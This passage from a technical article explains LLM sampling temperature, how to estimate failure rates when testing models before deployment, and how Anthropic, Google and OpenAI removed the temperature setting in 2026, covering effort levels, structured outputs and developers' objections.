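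The misuse figures describe deliberate attacks, so they don't apply to ordinary customers. They also can't simply be put into the formula for independent uses. Gray Swan recently ran a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, 94% of people who made 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% of all participants ever did. Some people probably made very few attempts, and success must also have depended on the person and the model.

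### Testing a model before deployment

A deployer should test the system users will get, with the same model version, temperature, truncation sampler, system prompt and tools, and on the same servers if possible. If a service no longer lets users set the temperature, the test should use the default. If agents will share messages once deployed, they should also share them in the test.

Each request needs several runs, but extra runs don't make up for having too few requests. Suppose a model always fails on 10 of 200 requests and never on the others. Ten runs of each request give 100 failures in 2,000 runs, or 5%. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. The correct margin is about 3 points, because the repeats add no information beyond the first run of each of the 200 requests. A tester can avoid this mistake by resampling whole requests to calculate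 the confidence interval, as Larsen did for each model's average consistency.

The deployer should also check the judge by having it label the same replies twice, and should read the replies it counts as failures. Larsen's nine mixed labels on identical text show that a judge can create flips even when the reply hasn't changed.

An interval is most useful when the deployer converts it into a number of failures. Suppose a test of 1,000 different requests, each run once, finds three harmful replies. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Over a million similar uses, that is about 600 to 9,000 harmful replies. If 9,000 would be unacceptable, the deployer needs a larger test or another safeguard before release.

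## The removal of the temperature setting in 2026

Developers who build on the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly can't choose a temperature any more. Anthropic and Google withdrew the setting in 2026, and OpenAI tells developers to leave it out whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. The change affects requests sent through an API, which lets a program use a model over the internet. The companies now recommend adjusting reasoning effort, which sets how much the model computes before it answers, and using written instructions and fixed output formats. These can improve answers, but none of them replaces temperature, which sets how the sampler draws each token.

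### What each company changed

Anthropic removed the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. On that model and later ones, according to Anthropic's migration guide, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default returns an error. Recent versions of the company's Python library don't define the three settings, so code that uses them fails before sending a request. Before Opus 4.7, models such as Sonnet 4.6 already rejected requests that set both temperature and top-p, as lbesenyei reported in *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list as available from November 9, came out after Opus 4.7, so the rule as worded should cover it, although Anthropic doesn't name it in the guide.

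Google moved away from the temperature setting in stages. An undated page for its app developers, Firebase's *model parameters*, recommended starting at a temperature of 0.2 for most uses and called temperature zero deterministic. By May 2026, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended keeping the defaults and told developers to remove the settings from their requests. The API still applied them, according to *DAY 0 Support* from LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many companies' models. But the control had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, as users complained in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun asked about another model and was told that this was "working as intended". He then asked whether the API would change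 too.

Google deprecated the temperature setting on July 21, 2026, according to its changelog. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set a temperature but ignore the value. Google announced that future generations would return an error instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as a temperature of 1, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64.

Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, came out on October 13. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k when they move to Gemini 4. The guide specifies errors for two older ways of controlling thinking but not for temperature, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 models reject the setting or ignore it. The guide still includes a tip to experiment with sampling settings, probably left over from an earlier version.

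OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't set a temperature for them. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's rule also removes token log-probabilities. Users of a reasoning GPT-6 model therefore can't use them to measure its confidence, and the hourly check that Chauvin and colleagues ran on other services wouldn't work. Users can still measure confidence by how well repeated answers agree.

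### The reasons they give

Google has given two reasons. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it wrote that the reasoning abilities of Gemini 3 models "are optimized for the default settings". Google Cloud later wrote that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". The second reason is hard to take literally for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Google publishes a fixed temperature, top-p and top-k for it, so the software draws tokens by the same rule on every request.

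Anthropic's guide doesn't explain the removal, but it tells developers who used temperature zero for determinism that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs". This agrees with the results of the thousand runs about Richard Feynman. OpenAI lists the settings as unsupported and gives no reason.

The way developers train reasoning models is one likely explanation, though this is an inference. If every attempt during reinforcement learning uses the same temperature, the model learns to reason well with that amount of randomness and gets no practice with more or less. Google's remark about optimisation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

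Long reasoning also makes a high temperature riskier. A 0.01% chance of derailing per token would spoil about 4% of the 398-token answers in the earlier example but 63% of 10,000-token ones. At a low temperature, a model may instead get stuck in a loop, repeating the same step. The loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, a small base model, are weak evidence about models trained to reason. None of the three companies mentions loops as a reason for the change.

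### Reasoning effort changes the probabilities

Effort settings existed before the temperature setting was removed. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's version, the thinking level, as a limit on how deeply the model reasons. Google Cloud's documentation defines the levels by how many tokens the model uses for thinking. The network has to run again for each of those tokens, so higher effort requires more computation, takes longer and costs more.

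The thinking becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer. If r stands for one possible line of reasoning, the chance of an answer is

p(answer | question) = Σ_r p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

Effort changes which lines of reasoning are likely, especially their length. Temperature changes how the sampler draws from the network's scores, in both the reasoning and the answer, but doesn't change the scores for a given text.

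Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers. Without thinking, the model gives the right one a probability of 40%. With thinking, 90% of its lines of reasoning lead to the right answer.

| Setting | Right answers | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking, greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| No thinking, T = 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| No thinking, T = 1 | 40% | 52% |
| No thinking, T = 2 | 45% | 51% |
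| Thinking, T = 1 | 90% | 82% |

When a model answers without thinking, changing the temperature cannot make the right answer more likely than a wrong one that ranks above it, because temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. Thinking can make the right answer the more likely one, but the model still samples its reasoning at random, so about one in five pairs of runs produces different answers. More effort makes answers more repeatable only if it leads more of the runs to the same answer.

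There is also no reason to expect more effort to produce more variety. A model that strongly favors Valparaíso when asked for a random city can reason for longer and still give that answer. In the Olmo 3 experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, making the model skip its reasoning hardly changed the variety of its answers.

Effort levels are also harder to compare across models than temperatures. A temperature of 0.7 specifies the same calculation in every model, but "high" effort means whatever the developer trained the model to do at that level. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, although its default is medium instead of high. Anthropic therefore advises developers to test several levels again whenever they change models.

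Anthropic warns that the highest effort level, "max", can lead Opus 5 to overthink simple tasks. Lowering effort reduces the thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, so a developer who wants a short reply has to ask for one. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends low effort for drafts, chat and other work where speed matters, and high effort for mathematics and difficult multi-step tasks.

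### Instructions and fixed formats

For consistent output, Google recommends putting explicit rules in the system instruction. Google wrote in its Gemini 3.5 Flash guide that this would "ensure" determinism, but changed the word to "improve" in the 3.6 Flash guide. The later wording is more accurate, because a rule can make one answer much more likely but can't remove the random draw.

Adding a rule to the instruction can make labels more consistent. Suppose one of the company reports labelled "positive" or "negative" earlier mixes good and bad news, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 51%. Two runs would then give the same label about half the time. If the instruction includes the rule that any profit warning makes a report negative, the probability of "negative" might rise to 99%, and two runs would agree 98% of the time. Over 1,000 such reports, about 20 labels would differ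 between the two runs, compared with about 500 without the rule. The rule may also make the labels more accurate, which a lower temperature can't do when the model's most probable label is wrong.

Fixed output formats, which Anthropic and Google call structured outputs, make a reply follow a set structure, such as a field that accepts only "positive" or "negative". Software usually enforces this by removing, before each draw, any token that would break the format. This resembles a truncation sampler, but it removes tokens based on the format rather than their probability. Suppose the model gives "positive" 50%, "negative" 30% and the start of a full sentence 20%. Removing the sentence option raises the two labels to 62.5% and 37.5%. Every reply then fits the format, but two runs give the same label only 53% of the time.

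Google and Anthropic have also stopped accepting prefilled replies, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. In one of Google's examples, the developer asks for a translation and starts the reply with "Translation:" so that the model doesn't add an introduction. Google now recommends instructing the model to output only the translation. This should work for simple formatting, but it is a poor substitute for prefilling when someone wants a passage continued from an exact point or a researcher wants to vary a reply's opening. Prefilling directly changed the first few tokens, where tuning narrows a model's choices most.

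### Settings that fail silently

Anthropic's error stops a program until someone fixes it. Google's approach with Gemini 3.6 Flash keeps the program running, but its behaviour may change without warning. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, the developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that a request can stay valid but lose controls the application relied on.

The change can be large. Suppose a program labels documents at a temperature of 0.2, which Google once suggested as a starting point, and the model gives one of two labels a 90% probability at T = 1. At 0.2, the odds of 9 to 1 become 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, so the program almost always returns the same label. If the service ignores the setting and uses T = 1, the other label appears in about one run in ten. Setting top-p to 0.95 doesn't prevent this, because the first label's 90% is below the 95% threshold, so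 the sampler also keeps the second.

A developer could lose the temperature setting without changing any code. On October 8, 2026, Google began automatically sending API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program written in June with a temperature of 0.2 could then receive answers from the new model at a temperature of 1. Developers can check for this by asking the model for a random five-digit number 20 times at temperature zero. If the numbers vary widely, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

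### Developers' objections

The most detailed complaint is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post on Google's developer forum. It argues that marketing writers and game designers need high temperatures for variety, customer service and data extraction need low ones for consistency, and researchers need to know and control the settings to replicate a study. One person who replied had already begun moving to GLM 5.2, which still let users set temperature and top-p.

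The objection about variety is weaker than it looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a higher temperature often adds nonsense before it adds many acceptable answers, and asking for several answers in one reply usually works better. Temperature can still help with variety, as Xu and Zhang found with Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 2. Gemini 3.6 Flash also limits variety by fixing top-k at 64, so a token ranked 65th or lower can never appear, even if it would lead to a good story.

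Temperature zero did not guarantee reproducible output from coding tools, although the post claims they need it for that guarantee. Relying on it for reproducibility is a common misuse of the setting, which Google encouraged on its Firebase page. Many people also lowered the temperature to make answers more accurate, although Renze and Guven found no significant change in overall accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1 in the models they tested.

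Temperature zero can make output much more consistent even though it doesn't guarantee identical output. In Larsen's experiment, the labels on harmful requests changed between runs less than half as often at temperature zero as at a temperature of 1. Anthropic's remark that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs is true, but it doesn't answer developers who only wanted less variation. Their complaint is the best supported, although Larsen tested small open-weight models and nobody has published the same comparison for the models that lost the setting.

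A low temperature also reduced the number of runs needed to test a prompt. One developer on the forum starts every test by setting the temperature to 0 and top-k to 1, then changes the system instruction. With so little randomness, most differences in the output come from the instruction. At a temperature of 1, a tester needs repeated runs. If one instruction works 90% of the time and another 80%, it takes about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated runs do measure what users will experience, which a single greedy run can't. Google Cloud also tells developers to remove the setting that requested several answers at once, so each run now needs its own request.

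Replication has become harder because researchers can't repeat an older study at its original temperature on a newer model. The forum post suggests that the cause is secret settings, but Google publishes the settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Older models may also be unavailable. Since September 18, Google has offered its Gemini 2.5 models only to people who had already used them, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to its successor.

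The author also argues that safety researchers need to test models across a range of temperatures. This mattered more when users could choose the temperature, since a model that refused at 0.3 might comply at 1. If everyone gets the same fixed settings, a test at those settings covers every user, and nobody can report reassuring results from greedy decoding that don't apply to the real service. Researchers lose one way to study how close a model is to behaving differently, but they can still estimate this by running the same request many times.

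### Where temperature is still available

Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can choose any temperature, but recommended values differ widely. La Rosa collected several in July 2026. The table shows how they affect tokens A, B and C from the first example, which have logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Where it is the default or recommendation | Probability of A | Two draws agree |
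|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Mistral's instruction-tuned models | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% | 69% |
| 0.8 | llama.cpp, a program for running models | 73% | 58% |
| 1.0 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs | 67% | 51% |

A study that runs every model "at its default" therefore varies the randomness as well as the model. At Mistral's default temperature, sampling is close to greedy decoding. The same downloaded model can also behave differently in two programs if one reads the temperature from the model's files and the other applies its own default. Researchers should set the temperature explicitly and report it, along with any truncation sampler.

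Some hosted models also still accept the setting. The GPT-6 models that offer an effort level of "none" allow developers to set temperature at that level, where the model doesn't reason. Giving up reasoning to control temperature may be worthwhile for a task such as sorting short messages into categories, but probably not for difficult mathematics, where reasoning usually matters more.

Base models need the temperature setting most because two of the companies' three replacements don't work on them. They have no effort levels and don't reliably follow instructions. A fixed format can still exclude invalid tokens, but it doesn't specify the task. Few companies host base models, so people who want to study or write with one mostly have to run it themselves. They can then control the temperature, the truncation sampler and the opening words of the text, which users of the newest hosted assistants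 largely can't.
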